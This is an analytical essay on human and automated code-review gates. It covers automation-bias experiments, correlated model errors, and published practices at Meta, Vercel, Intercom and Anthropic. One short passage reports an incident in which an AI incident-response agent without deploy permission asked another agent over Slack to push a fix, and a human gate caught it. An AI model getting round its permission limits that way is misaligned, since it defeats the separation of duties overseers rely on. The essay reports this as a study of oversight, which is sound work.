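Suppose an automated approver misses 40% of faults, and a colleague then reviews every change it has approved. If she also misses 40% of faults, independently of the software, 16% get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If she instead misses 90% of the faults that the software let through, 36% get past both (0.4 × 0.9). Her review then catches only four of every hundred faults, even though every released change has two recorded approvals.

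Her miss rate could be that high for two reasons. She may check less carefully because the software has already approved the change, or she may check as carefully as usual but miss faults because those that software misses are often hard for people to find too. In the earlier example with easy and hard faults, the second reviewer missed about 70% of the faults the first had missed, despite being no less careful.

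A human reviewer may miss a fault because seeing the software's verdict makes her less attentive, or because she lacks the knowledge to recognise the fault. Hiding the verdict may restore her attention, but it won't help if she lacks the knowledge. To find out which problem it has, a team can give some reviewers the same changes without the verdict. If they miss just as many faults, the team needs a reviewer with different knowledge, or a better test.

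### Relying on a machine in the cockpit

Much of the experimental evidence on automation bias comes from aviation research that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier began in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An automated approval can lead to both. A reviewer may overlook the timeout fault because the software didn't flag it, or may notice something odd but still accept the software's assessment that the change is safe.

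Skitka had 80 students fly a simple simulator in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average, they thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, so overrating it doesn't explain their behavior.

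The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to about 89. A company could see the same pattern after adding an automated approver. Incidents might fall because the software catches many faults, even though human reviewers catch far fewer of the faults it misses than they used to. The total number of incidents would not show this decline in human review.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which airline-style displays gave pilots a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

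In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) also tested whether a second person helps. They assigned 144 students to 48 crews of one and 48 crews of two, and told both members of each pair to monitor the instruments. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than the people working alone.

Across all the crews, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six events, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss only about 10%, and a difference that large would probably have shown up among 96 crews. However, the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment is therefore a better model of a colleague who approves changes between other tasks than of one who sets aside time to review.

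### Training and accountability

The crew experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group of students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others, and it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the training reduced omission errors, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

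A company policy that reviewers must check every automated approval resembles the instruction that didn't work. Explaining how people go wrong seems to help more, but mainly against bad advice. It didn't help with the case that matters most at a gate, where the software approves a faulty change without comment.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. These results give little reason to expect that recording an approver's name will make her read more carefully.

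Students in the simulators could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, but a code reviewer who wants to check an approval of the timeout has to open other files and work out how the service uses connections. The extra effort makes it more tempting to rely on the software, though a reviewer usually has more than a few seconds to decide.

### Reviewing code after a machine has commented

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested the effect on code review directly in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). They planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs, ranging from duplicated code to wrong logic, and collected 72 reviews from 29 experienced developers. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. In the rest, the developer started from a review that named every planted fault, which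 the researchers had written but said was machine-generated.

| Result | No automated review | ChatGPT's review shown | Complete review shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines commented on across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
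| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who received them added only about eight percentage points. If the developers' misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, they would have found half of the remaining 58%, as unaided developers would, and the two together would have caught 71%. Instead, the developers missed an estimated 86% of the faults that ChatGPT had missed, close to the 90% in the opening example. This estimate is rough because it mixes a mean with a median and assumes that the developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings. They kept 89% of its findings overall.

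This could be partly because the faults that ChatGPT missed were also hard for people to find. But developers who started from ChatGPT's review also concentrated on the lines it had commented on, an effect known as *anchoring*. Developers working from scratch varied much more in where they found problems. Anchoring can therefore also weaken a gate with several human approvers. If they all read the same automated review first, the faults they miss are likely to be more alike.

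Developers reported more issues when they started from ChatGPT's review, but most of the extra issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving averages of 2.2 for the planted faults, 1.8 for the other problems that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for the other problems that ChatGPT found. ChatGPT missed some serious faults, including a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

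The automated reviews also didn't save time, even when they named every planted fault. Developers seemed to take longer with them, probably because they had to read and check the comments, but the differences in the table are not statistically significant.

Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that with only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. The programs were small and unfamiliar, and GPT-4 is much weaker than the automated reviewers on sale in 2026. A better automated reviewer leaves fewer faults for the human to find, but people may also have more reason to trust it. The experiment did not test how carefully people read changes after the software has been right many times in a row.

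Earlier comments can also help. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments, and the comments helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Pointing a reviewer to one part of the code is useful if the fault is there or resembles one already found, but harmful if the serious fault is somewhere else.

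In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers hoped that software would catch subtle timing bugs that a person is unlikely to spot in a few minutes, but some worried that false alarms would distract from real problems. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people review code labelled as written by a language model. Reviewers spent longer on this code but didn't scrutinise it more thoroughly. The label concerned who wrote the code, so the result doesn't show how people react when software has approved it.

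There is little direct evidence so far. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited the 2024 experiment as a warning against trusting automated reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written changes as subjects that need controlled and field studies.

### What people notice that software does not

Comparisons of review comments suggest that people and software often notice different things. Even a careful human reviewer would add little if both tended to notice the same things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the comments from AI agents concerned defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed how to test it and passed on knowledge.

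*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 739 human comments on 240 pull requests with ChatGPT-4's reviews of the same pull requests. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the problems they raised.

The gap was even wider in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which studied the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Where people and software reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the software had missed in 109 of 139 cases. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the full repository, and the best of them raised 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of the software's, while formatting accounted for 2.8% of human comments and 19.0% of the software's.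 The gap may be smaller for code, because instruction files are written in ordinary language and have no tests.

These figures don't give a joint miss rate. The last two studies used human comments as the answer key, which leaves out every fault that people overlooked, including those that software would have caught. Many of the comments also concern readability or completeness, problems that would never have led to an incident. The studies suggest that a person who reviews a change independently can add a good deal to an automated review. The 2024 experiment suggests that she may add much less if she starts from the software's list.

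### When one family of models writes and reviews

An organisation might try to avoid these problems by using a second automated approver instead of a person. How much that helps depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

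After the researchers accounted for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the reviewer from another vendor should therefore help somewhat, but perhaps less as models improve.

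The 60% figure cannot be used as *r*, the correlation in the joint miss rate, because it describes what happens when both models are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Also, a reviewer who misses a fault can be wrong in only one way, by not reporting it.

In another test, closer to code review, the team used models to judge other models' answers. The judges gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and some did this especially for models from their own company. The same could happen when models from the same family write and review code. If the writing model treats a longer timeout as harmless, a reviewer with similar training may do the same.

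In the bug-detection test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of the bugs per review, and five reviews pooled together caught 53.6%. By a rough estimate, five reviews would have caught 97% if their misses had been independent. Unless the pooling discarded many correct findings, the five reviews mostly missed the same bugs.

Two reviews can look quite different and still share their most important misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52.2% of the distinct findings from two reviews by the same model appeared in both. Comparing the two lists can't reveal the faults that both reviews missed, even though a team might reasonably conclude from them that the second review had added a lot.

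Starting a new session removes one source of shared error. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviews in the conversation that produced the work with those in a fresh session that received only the finished product. The fresh session did better, while a second review in the original conversation gave no clear improvement. According to the paper, the instructions and reasoning in the original conversation anchor the model's judgement. A fresh session still uses the same model, so it doesn't add knowledge the model lacks.

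### Anthropic's claim about narrow agents

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude, a single family of models, produces about 80% of the code the company merges and has also become its primary reviewer. One of his reasons for giving each review agent a narrow task is that such agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but he gives no data for this claim.

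Narrow tasks probably make agents notice different things. An agent looking only for security holes can explore them more thoroughly than one that must also consider speed and style. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers weak support, since its data come from five of the project's own files, far too few to settle the matter. A single review session found 57% of the defects in those files, and a panel of three reviewers with different assigned roles found 84%. Three independent reviewers who each found 57% would have found about 92% together, so the reviewers' misses seem to have been only partly independent.

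But a narrow task only changes what a model looks for. If Claude doesn't know how a particular bank's system behaves when it stalls, assigning one copy to review security and another to review performance won't supply that knowledge. The caching bug in Claude Code passed both human and automated reviews at Anthropic.

Clinton also argues that if one agent makes a mistake, the others can catch it. That requires their tasks to overlap. If only one agent checks connection limits and it misses the timeout fault, the others have no reason to look for it. Narrower tasks overlap less, so the agents are less able to catch each other's mistakes. Several narrow agents could plausibly catch more faults than one general agent would, but the claim that they share no blind spots goes well beyond the evidence.

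Separate permissions can also fail to keep agents independent. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, an incident-response agent that could not deploy code asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

### Randomised evidence from breast screening

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, tested whether software can decide how many people should check a case. It assigned women either to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine every scan, or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast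 cancer screening*.

The researchers checked for harm partway through. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but there was no sign that detection had fallen.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the later results. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers than standard reading (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0). It reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

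The AI group also had 12% fewer *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a scan has appeared clear. These are the nearest equivalent to faults that pass a gate. The trial was designed to test whether interval cancers would be materially more common with AI, and it showed that they were not. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced them.

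For software releases, the trial supports using a risk score to decide which changes a second person should review. It does not support removing the only human reviewer, because a radiologist read every scan. It also does not show how much of the benefit came from assigning the readers rather than from the decision support, because the AI group had both.

Code reviewers also see more varied material than radiologists, who examine the same kind of image thousands of times. One code change may concern payments and the next a login screen. Screening programmes can follow the women they have cleared and count later cancers, but a company may never discover that a change leaked data. Meta's engineers also sometimes alter their changes to get a lower risk score, which has no equivalent in mammography.

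Evidence from breast screening also hints that humans and software miss some of the same cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer version of the software gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. The missed cancers were therefore much harder for the software too, although it still gave nearly half of them its highest score.

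Not all of those were misses in the ordinary sense. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers. In 68.9% of cases, the radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in hindsight. The timeout fault is similar because it isn't visible in the changed line, so no arrangement of reviewers will help unless one of them looks at something other than that line.

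### Ways to keep the checks independent

Several designs can make a human and an automated approver more independent. They address different causes, so a team may need more than one.

| Design | What it protects against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The human records a verdict before seeing the software's | Anchoring on the software's findings | The human may still relax, knowing that software will check |
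| Neither approver sees the other's verdict, and a third person settles disagreements | Anchoring and the temptation to give way | False alarms take up the third person's time |
| The team plants known faults | A loss of care that nobody notices | Kinds of fault that the team didn't think to plant |
| Models from different vendors write and review | Some errors specific to one vendor | Errors that most models share |

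Tufano and colleagues recommend having the human review first and using the automated review as a further check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they were asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. It also notes that explanations can make people rely on an AI more, and that they help only if checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A long justification attached to an automated approval could therefore make the human check worse.

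The drawback of having the human review first is that they have to read the whole change, including faults that software would have found in minutes. Clear-cut checks such as tests and formatting can still run beforehand, since their results aren't a verdict on whether the change is safe.

Breast screening has tried the second design. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading. A software team would need a high threshold. Anthropic's reviewer raises at least one finding on 31% of even the smallest changes, and few teams could discuss that many.

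Hiding the automated approver's verdict from the human reviewer may not be enough to make the two checks independent. In Skitka's simulator, students missed events that the aid had not flagged, so merely having an aid made them less watchful. A reviewer may relax in the same way if she knows that an automated approver will also check the change.

A team can measure this with planted faults, which are useful because real ones are so rare. If two changes in a thousand are harmful, as at Meta, someone who reviews ten changes a week will see about one harmful change a year, which is too few to show whether she is reviewing well. Clinton writes that Anthropic's security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes, and that these reviewers start in a shadow mode where people must approve their comments. He doesn't say how many of the planted changes the reviewers catch. A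 team could also plant faults to test its human approvers, with a safeguard that stops the faults from reaching production.

To measure what the human adds, the team should plant only faults that the automated approver has already passed, and enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 3 out of 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%. If they catch 10 out of 100, the range narrows to about 5% to 18%. The team should therefore pool results across its reviewers rather than report them for a single engineer.

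The team can also show the automated verdict to half the reviewers and hide it from the rest. Suppose reviewers catch 10% of the planted faults when they see the approval and 40% when they don't. About 32 planted faults in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If the automated approver misses 40% of faults, hiding its verdict would cut the share that both miss from 36% to 24%. If both groups catch 10%, hiding the verdict won't help, and the team should look for a reviewer with different knowledge.

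Using different models takes no extra human time, but a team should test the particular pair it plans to use. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) has one model write a program and another review it, then counts both the mistakes the reviewer fixes and the working code it breaks. Both counts matter if the reviewer may edit the change, because a different model may also introduce different faults.

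A check that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the code may be more independent than a second model. For example, the test with a simulated stalled bank would work even if every human and automated reviewer had approved ten seconds as safe. The human approver could then focus on whether the shop should make customers wait that long at all, the kind of question that seldom comes up in automated reviews.

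These designs take effort, and a team won't use them for every spelling correction. Where the human would approve without checking once the software has approved, the team could drop the human approval and record the change as approved by software alone. The records would then show which changes a person had checked.

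## What happened when automated systems approved changes without a human?

Meta, Vercel, Intercom and Anthropic let software approve some changes without a human, and all report that failures stayed level or became rarer. Their results show that automated approval can handle large numbers of changes without an obvious disaster. But none of them randomly chose which changes a person would review, so the results don't show whether a human reviewer would have prevented more failures.

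### How Meta's RADAR decides

Meta built RADAR because its engineers were producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. Adams and colleagues report that in one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and code per human-merged change rose by 105.9%. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

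RADAR first sorts changes by author, which can be a person or an automated source such as a codemod or runbook. A *deterministic codemod* is a program that applies a fixed transformation to many files, such as reorganising import statements. An AI codemod uses a language model for similar work, so its output can vary. A *runbook* is a set of standing instructions for RACER, Meta's coding agent, which was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study.

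| Source of the change | Risk score needed | Language-model review of each change | Human review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | None, because Meta vets the codemod itself |
| AI codemod | Safest 20% | Yes | None if it passes |
| Runbook on an approved list | Safest 50% | Yes | None if it passes |
| Other runbook | Safest 20% | Yes | None if it passes |
| Person | Safest 5% by default | Yes | After the merge, or none |

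Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated sources so far that the risk score hardly filters anything, which leaves the decision mostly to the language model.

Eligibility rules exclude open-source code, code under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and anything that already requires additional reviews. Human authors need a suitable job or more than ten merged changes in the past year. They must also be in an on-call rotation, so that somebody is responsible for the running code. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. A runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Meta also sets a daily limit for each runbook, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes, and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

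The language model then sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. Safe ones include formatting, comments, extra logging and the removal of unused code. Risky ones include logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. To approve a change, the model must find no risk and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is right when it rates its confidence at 8, so the rating is hard to interpret.

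The ten-second timeout changes how the service behaves, so it fits none of the safe categories. But Adams and colleagues also write that the model can approve a functional change if it rates the change correct and low-risk, so it could still approve the timeout.

After final deterministic checks, RADAR waits before merging a change from an automated source, and a person can reject the change during the delay. The change goes ahead if nobody looks at it, so this is a veto rather than an approval. Meta doesn't say how long the delay lasts or how often anyone uses it to reject a change.

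RADAR checks changes written by people in two steps. A change that passes *RADAR Verification* can merge immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then tests it against stricter, unpublished criteria. If the change meets them, it receives *RADAR Approval* and no longer needs the later review. The author is then the only person who has to act, though she can still choose to wait for a colleague.

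### What Meta's results show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, peaking at about 25,000 reviews a day. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. If other changes caused about two incidents per thousand, as Meta's earlier research found, the changes RADAR reviewed caused about 21 incidents.

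RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever approves them. In the earlier example based on Meta's data, the safest half of changes caused about an eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, and people reviewed both. The risk score alone could account for a large part of the gap. The remaining six- to sevenfold difference could come from the other filters, which favour tasks such as deleting unused code and which block runbooks with a recent incident. A careful human reviewer given only these changes might have done as well or better.

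The rates also use all reviewed changes as the denominator, including those RADAR did not merge. If every incident and revert came from the 331,720 changes RADAR merged, the incident rate per merged change would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be just over half the rate for other changes. Some of the changes RADAR turned down may have merged later with human approval, so the correct adjustment is uncertain.

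In a footnote, Adams and colleagues say that experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is the study's only direct evidence of what a person would have added. It rests on hindsight, and the footnote doesn't explain who the experts were or how they decided. Datadog engineers making a similar judgement thought an automated reviewer's comments would have mattered in 22% of incidents, so such judgements don't always conclude that review would have made no difference.

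During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR's approval rate was then 60.31%, but Adams and colleagues give no earlier rate for comparison. Their incident and revert figures cover all 535,290 changes without separating those before the switch from those after it. Meta may well have found that the wider threshold was safe, but readers can't confirm this from the published figures.

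Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70% shorter. Either way, simple changes would probably have closed faster than average even with a human reviewer.

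### The experiment nobody has published

To compare the two kinds of approval, Meta could take changes that RADAR is ready to merge and send a random half to human reviewers instead. Both groups would contain equally risky changes. To avoid automation bias, the reviewers shouldn't know that RADAR had passed the changes. Meta would count the incidents and reverts in each group, and the serious faults that reviewers stopped but RADAR would have released.

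The experiment would have to be very large because incidents are so rare among these changes. If automated approval caused eight incidents per 100,000 changes and human approval caused four, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 590,000 changes in each group. At its peak rate, RADAR could supply enough changes for both groups in about eleven weeks, but people would have to review half of them, which is the work RADAR is meant to save.

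Measuring reverts would make the experiment much smaller. If automated approval raised the revert rate from 1% to 1.5%, about 7,700 changes in each group would be enough to detect the increase, or roughly one day's approvals at the peak rate. The result would be less conclusive, because engineers revert some changes as a precaution and repair some faults without a revert. Meta has already randomly assigned reviewers in other trials, so it has the means to run this experiment.

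### Changes that skipped review at Vercel

Vercel, a web hosting company, has published the closest comparison. Its largest repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and until recently each one needed human approval. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how a language model now labels each pull request high-risk or low-risk based on its code, title and description. Software automatically approves the low-risk ones unless they touch files with designated code owners. Pull requests count as high-risk if they involve authentication, payments, security or infrastructure, or if they change at least 100 files.

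The model assesses whether a change needs human review and doesn't search thoroughly for faults. For changes it rates as low risk, the gate is therefore close to open promotion with automated tests. The model also rates a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, so a changed timeout in a general settings file might pass without human review.

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that merged without review and two of the 513 that were reviewed. If review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The reviews were also voluntary, and engineers may have asked for them when they felt unsure, which would make the reviewed group riskier to begin with. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate without review could be as high as 0.6%, compared with the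 0.39% it observed among reviewed changes.

Vercel concludes that mandatory review was already "theater", because 52% of reviews had produced nothing. But a reviewer with no comments may have read a correct change, and authors may take more care when they know a colleague will look. Still, reviewers had approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes, and the old rule probably added little but delay to many small edits.

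The time saved may have improved reviews of other changes. Large, high-risk changes got their first review after 9.0 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. However, the share of high-risk changes that people approved without proper review fell only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.9%. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

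### What Intercom's figures measure

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, approves over 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a reviewer made up of separate agents. One checks whether the code matches the stated intent, and others look for logical errors or safety problems. The system does not accept large pull requests, and any engineer can ask for a human review. Before expanding the system, Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that its records would satisfy SOC 2 and other standards.

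Intercom reports that deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%. It presents both figures as results of a nine-month programme to double the productivity of its whole research and development organisation. Intercom doesn't say for how much of that time software was approving changes, and new coding tools, smaller changes and better testing could all have affected downtime. Clinton repeats both figures immediately after the 19%, which could lead a reader to credit automated approval for them.

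The doubling is also hard to check. DX's *Doubling productivity of your engineering team using AI* explains that the programme's target was merged pull requests per employee, which Intercom treated as a proxy for impact. Deployment counts are a different measure, because one deployment can contain several pull requests and the workforce can grow. Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026) reports 180 deployments per workday in January 2026, but the account of automated approval has no counts from before and after the programme. It also doesn't say how many outages the 35% figure is based on. A few long outages can account for most of a year's downtime, so luck might explain much of a fall that size.

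Intercom tested automated approval directly in a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, and engineers reverted none of them. Even if 0.53% of such changes normally needed reverting, a group of 100 would have no reverts about 59% of the time, so the pilot could have exposed a very bad approver but not a moderately bad one. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, another 497 pull requests containing AI-written code reached production without human approval. Intercom doesn't give a separate revert rate for them.

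Intercom's revert rates are grouped by who wrote the code, not by who approved it. Engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. On the frontend, they reverted 0.22% and 2.00%, respectively. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, but software approves only about 19%, so people must have approved most of the AI-written code. People may also have written the hardest changes themselves. The low revert rates for AI-written code are compatible with good automated approval, but they reflect human approval at least as much.

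Intercom mentions a goal of automating more than 50% of approvals, which it says is meant to remove a bottleneck that pushes tired reviewers to approve without reading. That concern is reasonable, but a company with such a target needs a separate measure of the faults that automated approvals let through. Otherwise, it could meet the target by making the automated approver more lenient.

### Anthropic's tiers

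Clinton writes that Anthropic divides its code by risk and decides for each part how much to automate. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Where Claude reviews and merges code, Anthropic logs every approval with the reasons for it and sends the records to its security monitoring system, which treats agents as a possible insider threat. People review a sample of the approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. Clinton doesn't say what share of changes is approved by software, how large the sample is or how many faults reviewers have found in it.

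*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether each pull request needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Automated code and security reviews run on every pull request, and an open finding from either blocks the merge. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a summary in the Japanese trade press, lists examples for each approval level.

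| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a switch | 0 |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | 1 |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | 2 |

A second classifier can require human review even when a change's tier does not. Changes to caching and system prompts now need one human approval. These areas were the sources of two of the three faulty changes that users noticed in spring 2026. At least one of those changes had passed human review.

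The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, as long as reverts and incidents don't increase. This means deliberately giving up dual control for most changes. The team measures how many human approvals each pull request receives and how long the pull request waits for a person. It treats a rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that it has only moved the work elsewhere.

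From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked these figures. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts rose by 20%. The share could also have fallen because agents produced many more small, simple changes, or because the models improved. Engineers can often switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, and the revert figure might not include those cases.

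Automated review can also run for a long time without a person. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Repeated rounds can fix many faults, but the last one may find none only because it missed those that remain.

### Shadow mode and sampling

A trial in shadow mode lets a team compare an automated approver's verdicts with people's decisions before the verdicts count. Vercel's model labelled pull requests silently for about three weeks while engineers adjusted its instructions. In the next phase, engineers could see and dispute the labels, but still had to approve every change. Anthropic also starts its own new reviewers in shadow mode. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that the company advises most teams to run the product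 in observe-only mode before they make its approval a condition of merging.

Shadow mode reveals changes that the software would have approved but people rejected, while faults that both missed stay hidden at least until they cause trouble. A short trial will also contain few such faults. Vercel's three-week silent trial covered about 1,200 pull requests, only some of them under the final instructions. If two in a thousand had been harmful, the trial would have contained two or three.

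Once software approves changes alone, a team can have people review a random sample of them. If a fraction *q* of the approved changes are faulty and reviewers always recognise a fault, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 0.1% of changes are faulty, reviewers who recognise every fault need to check about 3,000 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only 30% of faults, they need to check about 10,000.

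| Share of approvals that are faulty | Sample needed if reviewers recognise every fault | Sample needed if they recognise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.004% | 75,000 | 250,000 |

The last row roughly matches the estimated incident rate for RADAR's changes. Even with perfect reviewers, Meta would have to check almost a quarter of the 331,720 changes it merged to have a 95% chance of finding one that would cause an incident. A team that merges 100 automatically approved changes a week would need more than six months to rule out a 0.1% fault rate, even if it checked every change.

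A clean record of 3,000 changes is weaker evidence for automated approval than it sounds, and human approval has produced one too. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in which Claude wrote the fixes and people approved every change. Anthropic reported no customer-facing incidents or rollbacks, but the true rate of such failures could still have been about 0.1%. An automated approver with the same record might be as good as those people, or several times worse.

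Anthropic's practice of sampling riskier changes more often makes better use of reviewers' time but makes the overall fault rate harder to estimate. Suppose software approves 10,000 changes, of which 1,000 look riskier and have a fault rate of 0.5%, while the other 9,000 have a rate of 0.05%. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one faulty change. A sample of 800 riskier changes and 200 others would contain about four. That is a rate of about 0.4%, more than four times the true overall rate of 0.095%, so the team has to weight each group's fault rate by its share of all 10,000 changes to report the overall rate correctly.

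The weighted sample also includes few changes that the software rates as safe, so it could miss a timeout change that the software rated wrongly. A team should reserve part of its sample for approvals chosen entirely at random, and have people review them without seeing the risk score.

It also helps to decide beforehand which result will stop automated approval. Vercel set its limit at a revert rate of 5.1%, three times its normal rate. Engineers reverted only about 0.2% of low-risk changes, so that rate could have risen tenfold without reaching the limit. Meta has a stricter rule for runbooks: a single incident within 60 days makes a runbook ineligible. The rule works only if Meta traces the incident to the right change, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge is difficult when several changes merge close together.

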